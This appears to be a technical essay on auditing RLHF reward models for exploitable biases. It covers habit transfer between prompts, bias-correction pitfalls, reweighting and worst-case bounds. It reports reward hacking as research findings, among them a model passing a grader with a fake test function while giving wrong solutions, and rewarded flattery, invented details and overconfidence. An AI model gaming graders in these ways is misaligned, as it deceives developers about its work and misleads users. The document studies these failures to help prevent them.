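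OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid talking about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

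The amount of transfer can be expressed as a ratio k, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) defines as the change in a trait without the training prompt divided by the change with it. According to the paper, k should lie between 0 and 1 in many settings. In OpenAI's case, k was close to 1 if the trait is the logarithm of how often the model mentions goblins.

Even slight carryover between groups can reverse a forecast. In the flattery example at λ = 1, the log-odds of flattery rise by 2 in the small group. If a fraction k of this rise carries over to the other prompts, their log-odds shift by 2k − 0.05, which is positive for any k above 0.025. With k = 0.5, flattery on the other prompts rises from 10% to 22% instead of falling to 9.6%. Further training would push it back down, but only slowly, because flattery reduces reward so little on those prompts. If the policy could not distinguish the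 two groups, it would flatter equally in both, and the average effect would be the better predictor.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how much a trained behaviour transfers between prompts. They fine-tuned two small models on each of four behaviours, one of which was always using the word "Goblin", under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. When Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. When it was trained under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the difference was 61.9 points.

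The researchers argue that a habit spreads widely if the training prompt elicits a character close to the model's default one. To measure closeness before fine-tuning, they compared the model's average internal activations under each prompt with those under its default prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the habit tended to stay with that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They caution that the distance predicts which prompts will confine a habit more than others, but not how far a particular habit will spread.

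The narrow result for Playful Mentor seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, since the Nerdy prompt also asked for a playful mentor. Part of the conflict may come from the units. If a word rises from 1% to 50% of responses with a prompt and from 0.01% to 0.5% without it, both rates rise fiftyfold, but the final rates differ by 49.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues would call this effect narrow, while by OpenAI's measure it transfers completely.

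Earlier training may also affect how widely a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit under the default prompt and then trained it on sycophancy under other prompts, the sycophancy spread more widely. The difference between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit learned late may spread further than it would in a model fine-tuned only once.

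These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers also tested transfer in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under a task-specific prompt, with a grader that accepted a fake test function written by the model. The model had never used this exploit before training. After training, it used the exploit while giving an incorrect solution in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt. The rate was 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade the exploit, 41.8% under the default prompt and 54.7% under the helpful-assistant prompt, so an auditor would have been wrong to expect the exploit only under the training prompt.

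In inoculation prompting, developers try to confine a trait by training under a prompt that asks for it, so that the model associates the trait with the request. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that after supervised fine-tuning with this method, misaligned behaviour appeared only very rarely under the default prompt. It did not test reinforcement learning. Inoculation worked much less well in Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, where the model still exploited the grader in 23 to 45% of responses under the same four prompts.

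Penalizing changes in the model's behaviour under its default prompt was more effective. It reduced the exploit to at most 0.2% of responses under each of the four prompts, including the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the exploit, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The researchers suggest that discouraging the exploit under the default prompt made the model less likely to try it under the training prompt, so reinforcement learning had fewer examples of it to reward. If so, the effect of a penalty can transfer between prompts, as the effect of a reward can.

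### Many groups and few examples

Dividing an audit into groups leaves fewer examples in each. Suppose an auditor has 500 pairs of responses, spread evenly over 20 topics, and the effect on reward varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.045 for the average effect but 0.2 for each topic. If the true effect is zero in every topic, the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.37 on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. An auditor who reports only the most striking topic will tend to exaggerate its effect, and may report one that doesn't exist.

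The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 topics would have to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The estimates that pass would still be exaggerated.

Partial pooling does, by moving each group's estimate toward the overall average:

adjusted estimate = average + V/(V + s²) · (group's estimate − average).

V is the variance of the true effects across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's estimate. The adjusted estimate stays near the average when groups differ little or samples are small, and moves toward the group's own estimate as group differences and sample sizes increase.

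Partial pooling can understate a single large effect. In the flattery example, if there are 40 equally large groups of prompts and the effect is +2 in one and −0.05 in the other 39, V is about 0.10. With 25 pairs per group, partial pooling reduces an estimate of 2 to 1.44. With five pairs, it reduces the estimate to 0.68, which is much too low but still far above zero. An auditor looking for rare problems should therefore use partial pooling to choose which groups to examine, then estimate their effects from new data.

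Held-out confirmation means testing a finding on data that wasn't used to select it. If the auditor in the example with 20 topics chose the topic with the largest estimate and collected 100 new pairs for it, the earlier selection would not bias the new estimate, which would average zero with a standard error of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested candidate preferences in two stages. The first used a validation set with a Bonferroni correction, and to pass, an attribute had to raise the reward and reduce a language model judge's preference for the response. Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics passed. The researchers then tested these on unseen prompts at a stricter threshold and required the result to hold for at least two of the three language models that rewrote the responses. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven effects may still be real,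 since failing a strict test does not show that an effect is zero, but an auditor who stopped at the validation set would have reported all 17 as established.

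## Effects measured on the text of the policy in training

An attribute's effect on reward, measured on a fixed collection of responses, becomes less predictive of what the policy will exploit as training changes the policy's writing. Compliments that raised the reward of short, plain answers may have no effect on the reward of the long, warm answers the policy writes a few hundred steps later. An auditor can instead repeat the measurement on the policy's current responses throughout training. If the policy is optimal at every value of the optimization strength λ, these repeated measurements add up exactly to the total change in the attribute's frequency.

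### The total change as a sum of local terms

Fix a prompt and raise λ gradually from zero. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy's formula and differentiating with respect to λ leaves r(y) minus the derivative of log Z, which is the mean reward of the current policy's responses. So

d/dλ log π_λ(y) = r(y) − E_λ[r].

A response becomes more likely while it scores above the policy's current average and less likely once it scores below. Multiplying by A(y), which is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and averaging over the policy's responses gives

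d/dλ E_λ[A] = E_λ[A · (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(A, r).

The change in the attribute's frequency between the base policy and the policy at λ is therefore the integral of Cov_s(A, r) as s goes from 0 to λ. Each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, both measured on the text of the policy that is optimal at s. The reward gap on the base policy's text is used only in the covariance at s = 0.

In the 90/10 example, where a few of the responses with the attribute score far above all others, measuring the gap again during training makes the forecast much more accurate. An auditor who assumes that the base policy's gap of −0.6 will persist forecasts that the attribute will fall from 10% of responses to 3.2% at λ = 2. If the auditor instead optimizes to λ = 1, measures a gap of 2.43 on the new text and extrapolates from there, the forecast is 75%, compared with a true figure of 82%.

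The local reward gap is still an association, and it equals the local effect only if responses with and without the attribute are otherwise alike. Repeating the measurement as λ increases can help distinguish an association from an effect. In the example where good responses scored 1 and bad ones 0, two attributes both started with a reward gap of 0.4. The first was only more common in good responses, while the second itself added 0.4 to the reward. The first attribute's gap shrinks to 0.14 at λ = 2 and to less than 0.01 at λ = 5, because hardly any bad responses are left. The second attribute's gap stays at 0.4.

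This works because quality has a maximum in the example. If a better response always exists, an association can persist at every λ.

### Graded attributes

The same derivation works if A(y) is a number, such as the length of the response. Suppose the reward is h(a), which depends on the level a of the attribute, plus a part unrelated to a. If a is normally distributed over the policy's current responses, Stein's lemma gives

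d/dλ E_λ[a] = Var_λ(a) · E_λ[h′(a)].

The attribute's average level therefore rises in proportion to the slope of h at the levels the policy currently produces. The slope at other levels may be irrelevant.

The difference is visible in an example where length L, in hundreds of words, contributes 0.6L − 0.05L² to the reward. The first hundred words add 0.55 points, but the tenth hundred subtract 0.35. The base policy's responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100.

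| λ | Average length under the optimal policy | Forecast from the slope on the base policy's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 327 words | 330 words |
| 10 | 450 words | 600 words |
| 100 | 573 words | 3,300 words |

By λ = 10, both the slope and the variance have halved, so length grows a quarter as fast as it did at first. Length never passes 600 words, where the slope is zero.

An audit that compares a short version of a response with a long one measures the average slope of reward between those two lengths. The verbose mathematics answers that Fein and colleagues tested averaged 477 words, so the results don't show how reward would change as an answer grew from 900 words to 1,000. The same problem affects any attribute that can accumulate, such as compliments or bullet points. An auditor who labels responses only as having or lacking compliments can't tell whether a fifth compliment still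 raises the reward.

### Reliance and correlated attributes

Lamparth and colleagues include this dependence on the text in their definition of a reward model's bias. They represent attributes as numerical features computed from a prompt and response, and fit the best linear approximation to the reward using those features. They call each coefficient the reward's reliance on that feature. Reliance depends on the set of features and the distribution of text as well as the reward. In the length example, the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.3 on the base policy's text, 0.15 on the text at λ = 10, and zero on text that averages 600 words.

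In one version of the definition, they first subtract each prompt's average from the reward and the features. This removes differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy. Call the resulting coefficients g, and let C be the matrix of covariances between features within prompts, with both measured on the current policy's text. The path identity then becomes

d/dλ E_λ[φ_j] = Σ_k C_jk · g_k,

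where φ_j is the jth feature. A feature's average level changes because of its own coefficient and also because of the coefficients of every feature correlated with it. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still rise.

The formula also shows why correcting one bias can worsen another. A common correction estimates how much the reward relies on a feature such as length, then subtracts that feature's contribution. This guarantees that repeating the audit on the same text will show zero reliance on length and unchanged reliance on everything else. But the correction also changes how much the policy moves toward every attribute correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" when another undesirable attribute changes and the true reward does not improve.

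Suppose the reward is a · length + b · confidence + w · quality, with a and w positive, and the designer cares only about quality. In the base policy's text, the three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Length has correlation ρ with confidence and σ with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. A linear reward shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing its covariances, so subtracting the length term changes the optimal policy's average confidence by −λρa and its true reward by −λσaw.

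| Correlation of length with confidence (ρ) | Correlation of length with quality (σ) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 | None | Rises | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | Rises | Rises | Improvement with a relocated bias |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | Rises | Falls | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

The same correction to the same reward model has four different outcomes, depending on which base policy the developer trains. An auditor who tests the reward model on a benchmark of other models' responses would get the same results in all four cases.

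Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed λ, they construct four base policies that lead to the four outcomes while the audit data stay the same. No score calculated from the audit, including ranking accuracy, win rate and reliance itself, can therefore tell the four outcomes apart, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit.

According to a second theorem, the auditor can identify the outcome by also comparing text from the policy optimized for the original reward with text from the one optimized for the corrected reward. This is close to true by definition, because the researchers define the outcomes by how the true reward and the undesirable features differ between those two policies. The auditor also needs some measure of true reward and a list of features to check. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result certifies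 only "no substitution within the measured panel".

### A length penalty that raised confidence

To look for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions. They used one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps each time.

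| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence–correctness AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open answers) | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence carries no information. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident, less accurate, and worse at indicating which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

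The penalty depended only on length, so with length held fixed, confidence had the same effect on reward in all 12 runs. An auditor who measured that effect perfectly would have predicted the same change in confidence with and without the penalty.

The experiment doesn't establish how the penalty raised confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which already lowers reward models' scores. By the formula above, though, the penalty would raise confidence even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score, as long as this policy's shorter responses were more confident on average. The policy may also have lost some accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer. Repeating the run with a reward that ignored confidence would help separate these explanations.

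Sycophancy did not follow the same pattern. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If the same association held for the policy in training, a length penalty should have made the policy more sycophantic. The researchers found no statistically significant change in how often it gave in to the user. The two results may not conflict, because the prompts and the measure of sycophancy were different, but they show that it is risky to apply a correlation from one set of text to another.

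The researchers also re-tested two published corrections for length bias by applying them to five reward models and selecting responses by best-of-N. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which an auditor would probably have considered a success.

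Best-of-N, however, only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, reward still correlated negatively with length for all four of the newer reward models after the correction. For three of them the correlation was stronger than before, so Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the correction had reintroduced the bias under selection. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the correlation within prompts after the correction was positive for all five reward models and larger than before for the four newer ones.

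Differences between prompts can explain this. If long answers tend to belong to prompts with high rewards, the pooled data will show a positive association between length and reward even when length has no effect within a prompt. Subtracting that association from the reward makes the reward model penalize the longer of any two answers to the same question.

The quality of the selected responses changed less consistently. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its starting value for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The second correction, which Fein and colleagues developed, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, and it improved results for four of the five reward models.

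Such failures could easily go unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had shifted the bias to another attribute. Twelve reported improvement on an optimized policy's text but did not fully check for other undesirable attributes.

### From corrected rewards to unedited ones

The two theorems are about correcting a reward, but an auditor usually wants to know how training on the uncorrected reward will change a policy. A similar negative result applies to that question. In the example with three features, optimizing the uncorrected reward changes average confidence by λ(b + ρa). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, confidence rises by 0.5λ for a base policy with ρ = 0.3 and falls by 0.3λ for one with ρ = −0.5. The attribute effect of confidence is 0.2 in both cases. An audit of other models' responses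 gives the same results for both policies, so it can't predict even the direction of change for every base policy.

This argument depends on the audit using text from somewhere other than the base policy. An auditor who samples from the base policy can measure ρ. In the ideal case, the auditor can also calculate the attribute's frequency at any λ from the rewards of those samples, as the covariance formula implies. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on a general benchmark, but not against auditing before training.

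It also shows only that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, benchmark accuracy was a moderately good predictor, and using the base policy's own responses did not clearly improve the prediction. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite RewardBench 2, which found that reward models with high scores can fail in PPO when the policy comes from a different model family. The dependence on the base policy is probably real, but none of this evidence shows how often it reverses a forecast about a particular attribute.

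The positive result is much less useful for an unedited reward, where it means only that an auditor can learn what the optimized policy does by examining that policy.

### Reweighting an audit toward the policy's text

An auditor might try to estimate local effects without training anything, by giving more weight to the audited responses that the future policy is more likely to write. This is called transport. If τ(y) is the attribute effect for response y, then

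E_policy[τ] = E_base[(policy(y)/base(y)) · τ(y)].

For the idealized optimum, the ratio of probabilities is exp(λr(y))/Z, as before. The result estimates the attribute's average effect on reward in text from a policy that doesn't exist yet.

The idea has precedents outside reward modelling. *Text-Transport* (2023) introduced an estimator that uses the causal effects of language in one distribution of texts to estimate those effects in another, for example from texts written for an experiment to more natural ones. In economics, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil's policy-relevant treatment effect averages the effect of a programme over the people whose participation a proposed reform would change, instead of over the whole population. The factor p(1 − p) similarly gives most weight to prompts where the policy is about equally likely to produce text with or without the attribute.

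Transport fails when a few responses carry most of the weight. A measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each response. It is roughly the number of responses from the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. In the 90/10 example, 1,000 responses from the base policy have an effective sample size of about 880 at λ = 0.5, 260 at λ = 1 and 15 at λ = 2. At λ = 2, 82% of the new policy's output comes from 1% of the base policy's responses.

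The maximum effective sample size shrinks as the policy moves away from the base policy. As a share of the original sample, it can't exceed exp(−KL), where KL is the new policy's divergence from the base policy on that prompt. This is because the average squared ratio under the base policy equals the average ratio under the new policy, which is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality. At a divergence of 10, an auditor needs more than 22,000 base responses to a prompt to match one response from the new policy. Bai and colleagues reported divergences that typically stayed below 100, so a policy may move much too far for reweighting to be practical while staying within the normal range for training.

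Best-of-N is a more favourable case. If no rewards are tied, the effective share is (2N − 1)/N², so 1,000 base responses count as about 121 when N = 16 and about 31 when N = 64.

The effective sample size can also come out far too high, because it is calculated only from the sampled responses and misses any heavily weighted response that wasn't drawn. If an auditor draws 100 responses in the 90/10 example and none of them scores 4, the weights at λ = 2 look almost even and the calculated effective sample size is 93, while the true value is about 1.5.

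Transport also requires the probability of each audited response under the model that wrote it, which an auditor often lacks for human text or responses from commercial models. The idealized weights also treat every prompt separately, so they would not have predicted that mentions of goblins would spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality to the rest of ChatGPT.

### Reweighting in practice

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses reweighting to correct the reward model itself. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the base policy. If the model can't represent human preferences perfectly, it will fit them best on those responses and less well on what the policy produces later in training. Collecting more preferences about the base policy's responses doesn't solve this, because the remaining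 errors are in text the base policy rarely produces.

A small simulation in the paper illustrates the problem. The policy chose points in a plane, and the reward model was a very simple network. As the policy moved away from its starting distribution, the reward model quickly became less accurate at ranking the policy's choices, and the true reward rose at first and then began to fall.

The proposed remedy is to pause training at intervals and refit the reward model to the original preference data, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to write. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' probability ratios. The paper's bound on the error is proportional to the largest possible weight, so the amount of data needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of that weight.

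In the language model experiments, the weights varied too much to use directly, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. With this change the method is more stable, but it no longer estimates what the reward model would learn from the current policy's text.

The method still improved the results. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, scored the policy's summary above the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after one refit of the reward model and 73.6% after two. But each refit also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a comparison using one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one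 refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain may therefore have come from letting the policy move further rather than from reweighting.

This is reasonable evidence that reward models become less reliable as a policy's text changes, but only indirect evidence about attribute effects. Ackermann and colleagues did not measure how much any particular attribute affected reward before and after the shift. Their method also refits the reward model during training, so an auditor's measurements on the first version may not apply to the second.

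### Measuring after a short pilot

The remaining option is to optimize a policy briefly and then measure its text. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run with any corrected reward model, using at least two base policies from different model families. They advise tracking length, confidence and sycophancy even if the correction targets only one of them. The same procedure works for an uncorrected reward model.

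A pilot is most informative if the auditor measures the reward gap on the new text as well as the attribute's frequency. In the 90/10 example, best-of-4 reduces the attribute from 10% of responses to 3.9%. Responses with the attribute score 0.6 points lower than the rest in the base policy's text, but about 3 points higher among the selected responses. Stronger selection or further training would then favour the attribute, which an auditor could predict from the new gap but not from the fall in frequency.

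Best-of-N takes little compute and gives a policy's output at a known strength of selection, but it can't show a habit spreading to other prompts or a policy learning to write something that the base policy almost never writes. A short training run can show both, but it takes more compute. Ackermann and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model with PPO for 507 minutes on eight GPUs, so a pilot a third as long would take nearly three hours. A large commercial model would need much more compute.

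The pilot also has to run long enough for exploitation to appear. A pilot of 60 steps would have ended before any exploitation began in the CHERRL experiments. If the policy later switches to exploiting a different pattern, as in some of the runs of Lyu and colleagues, an early result can correctly identify the first pattern but miss the one exploited at the end of training.

Real training also moves along the path at a varying rate. Many PPO implementations divide rewards by their current spread. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, this changes the effective strength of the KL penalty whenever the spread changes. An auditor who extrapolates from a pilot at a constant rate may therefore misjudge the size of a change even after predicting its direction correctly.

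Measuring after a pilot should usually give a better forecast than measuring on a fixed dataset, because the pilot reflects the base policy's correlations, its starting frequencies and, if the pilot involves training, how the policy generalizes. The main disadvantage is also because of this specificity: the forecast applies to only one combination of reward model, policy and training recipe. A developer who changes any of them needs a new pilot, and a reward model's publisher can't run one for every policy that others might train with it. None of the experiments described here compared the two approaches by measuring an attribute at successive checkpoints and checking whether those measurements predicted its later frequency better than the original audit did.

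## Largest effects and rare responses

An audit or a short pilot can miss a rare kind of text on which an attribute raises the reward much more than usual. Suppose flattery adds 0.1 to the reward of 99% of the base policy's responses and 5 to the reward of the other 1%. The average effect is about 0.15, and a sample of 50 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare ones. Strong optimization could still make those responses common. An auditor worried about this can look for the largest effect instead of the average one.

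### Three definitions of the worst case

The simplest worst case is the maximum over all texts, which is 5 in this example. It ignores how likely a policy is to write that text, so a single absurd string can determine it.

The mean of the top few per cent of effects, known in finance as expected shortfall, takes some account of how often large effects occur. The top 1% of effects average 5, the top 2% average 2.55 and the top 5% average 1.08. The mean depends heavily on the percentage chosen, and the audit doesn't determine which percentage is right.

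A third definition limits how far the policy can move. It is the highest average effect under any distribution of responses Q whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most δ. Writing τ for the attribute effect on a response, this equals

max E_Q[τ] = min over η > 0 of (δ + log E_base[exp(ητ)]) / η.

The formula follows from the argument that gave the optimal policy, with τ in place of the reward and η in place of λ. For any Q, E_Q[τ] − (1/η) · KL(Q ‖ base) is at most (1/η) · log E_base[exp(ητ)]. If the divergence is at most δ, then E_Q[τ] is at most the expression in the formula. This holds for every η, so minimizing over η gives the tightest bound. Multiplying each response's base probability by exp(ητ) and rescaling gives the distribution that reaches this bound.

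For δ = 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the best η in the example is about 0.82. The second kind of response then makes up 36% of the resulting distribution, and the average effect is 1.85.

| KL limit (nats) | Share of responses where flattery adds 5 | Worst-case average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 36% | 1.85 |
| 3 | 77% | 3.87 |
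| 4.6 or more | 100% | 5 |

When δ is very small, the worst case is approximately the average effect plus √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the effects. An auditor can estimate the average and standard deviation from an ordinary sample. For larger δ, the worst case depends on rare responses, and, as with transport, an estimate from a sample that misses them is far too low.

The choice of δ is also a problem. A KL limit of 100 nats, the upper end of what Bai and colleagues typically saw, excludes very little, since under it a policy could always write a kind of text whose base probability is e^(−100).

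### Why the worst case is not a forecast

All three quantities limit what a policy can gain from an attribute. The KL version limits the attribute's average effect on the text of any policy within δ nats of the base policy. The mean of the top 5% does the same for any policy that makes no response more than 20 times as likely as the base policy does. If responses with and without the attribute are otherwise alike, the shift in the attribute's log-odds can't exceed λ times the maximum effect. This last limit fails if the attribute accompanies something else that the reward favours.

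A policy may stay far below these limits because it optimizes the whole reward, not just the attribute's effect. Suppose the base policy flatters 10% of the time on both kinds of response in the example, and all responses would score the same without flattery. At λ = 2, the optimal policy flatters 96% of the time. Suppose instead that the 1% of responses where flattery adds 5 are incoherent and, without flattery, score 8 points less than the others. Even with flattery, they score about 3 points below the rest, so the optimal policy almost never produces them and flatters only 12% of the time. The effects of flattery are the same in both cases, so all three worst-case measures are also the same.

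*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalizes this point by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a response's true acceptability and a spurious feature. A response with a large spurious component therefore gains probability only if its total score is high enough. In the paper's two-response example, optimization lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed predictive in training.

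The policy must also have a realistic chance of producing the text. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated search over tokens to find inputs that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but the probability that Llama 2 7B-chat would write it was about e^(−1340).

A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only responses from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's outputs by reward. The string is a real weakness of the reward model, but a policy under a KL penalty would gain little by exploiting it.

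Difficulty can also slow exploitation of text that is much easier to reach, as it may have done for the rigid format in CHERRL.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Whether rare high-scoring text raises reward enough to justify the added KL divergence depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. If an attribute's effects τ are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(ητ) is infinite for every positive η, so the worst case is infinite under any positive KL limit, however small.

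Kwa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards. If the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They construct a policy that behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally writes a response with an extremely high reward.

Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses and otherwise matches the base policy gains more than 10 points of average reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. A policy that scores above a million in one response out of 100,000 gains the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

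The paper then treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality does not, a policy can gain unlimited reward without being any better than the base policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If both have light tails, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice. For example, a reward model's errors about flattery might be larger on poor answers.

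The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. The authors think reward and KL divergence would more likely both become large during training, and the effect on quality would then depend on the training dynamics. A model with a limited response length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. The theorem is therefore relevant in practice only if rewards look heavy-tailed up to very high values.

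To check this, the researchers had Starling score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, which implies a light tail. A smaller reward model's scores on random tokens also looked normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Llama's responses are the better guide because they resemble what a policy writes at the start of training. But 16,000 samples give little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the reward can have a lighter or heavier tail on text from a partly trained policy.

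Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially to study them. They propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more severely penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the example with probability 1/t³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty rises as the rewarded response becomes rarer. In their experiments, this penalty limited extreme rewards better than the KL penalty did.

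A policy can still exploit an attribute when the tails are light, even though light tails rule out unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence. In the flattery example, no effect exceeded 5, but the optimal policy still flattered 96% of the time at λ = 2 when all responses were otherwise equal.

### Searching for large effects

Nobody can score every possible text, so finding large effects requires a search. Wang and colleagues searched over descriptions of attributes when they audited Skywork-V2-8B. They gave a language model several responses to each prompt, with their rewards, and had it propose attributes that seemed more common in the high-scoring ones. They then had another model add each attribute to some responses and remove it from others. They kept the attributes that best combined a higher reward with disapproval from a separate judge, asked a language model for variations on them,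 and repeated the process.

The preference for three spaces between words shows why repeating the search can help. The search began with a response that happened to contain a typo, suggesting that the reward model favoured spelling errors, but errors lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words then raised it by 0.91, and exactly three spaces raised it by 0.41. The judge preferred the version with three spaces in only 3% of pairs. A search that discarded every attribute with a negative effect would have stopped before finding this preference.

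When the total number of candidates was the same, searches with five rounds gave better results than those with three, and three rounds gave better results than one. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that more rounds are better.

Several of the 17 candidates from the main search would be undesirable in a deployed model. These included claiming to have searched for information about an event that never happened, telling people who believe a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism, and answering requests for help with unethical behaviour by describing the mistakes that get people caught.

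The method searches for attributes with a large average effect within a topic, so it might discard a trick that has a large effect on only a few responses. It also has trouble with rare attributes. When Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial preferences, the language model was most likely to propose the right attribute if a moderate share of the sampled responses had it. It could propose only attributes that appeared in the samples, although later variations might reach others.

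The researchers did not train a policy against Skywork-V2-8B to see whether it would exploit any of these preferences. They caution that it might not, because some of the rewarded text may be very far from what the base policy writes. Triple spaces seem likely to be an example, since language models rarely produce them. A policy seems more likely to exploit the preference for invented details, because language models already produce them.

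Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search over texts instead of attributes. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to guide a language model as it writes. To find bad responses with high rewards, they start with a model trained to prefer bad responses. At each step, they choose one of the model's five most likely next tokens that raises the reward, adjusting for how likely the token is. To find good responses with low rewards, they start with a well-behaved model and choose tokens that lower the reward.

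In one example, the reward model gave −1.21 to a refusal with erratic capital letters and 2.08 to an answer that complied with the same harmful request. REFORM found more good responses with low rewards than two methods that did not use the reward model to guide the search. It did about as well as those methods at finding bad responses with high rewards, which are the ones a policy would exploit. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more of these bad responses, but they were less readable.

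Restricting each step to likely tokens keeps the search closer to what a policy might write than an unrestricted search over strings would, but the whole response can still be very unlikely. If each token is e times less likely than the one the model would normally choose, a response of 100 tokens is e^100 times less likely than an ordinary one. This overstates how unlikely such text is, because a policy might write something similar in other words, but REFORM does not estimate how often a policy would write anything like the responses it finds.

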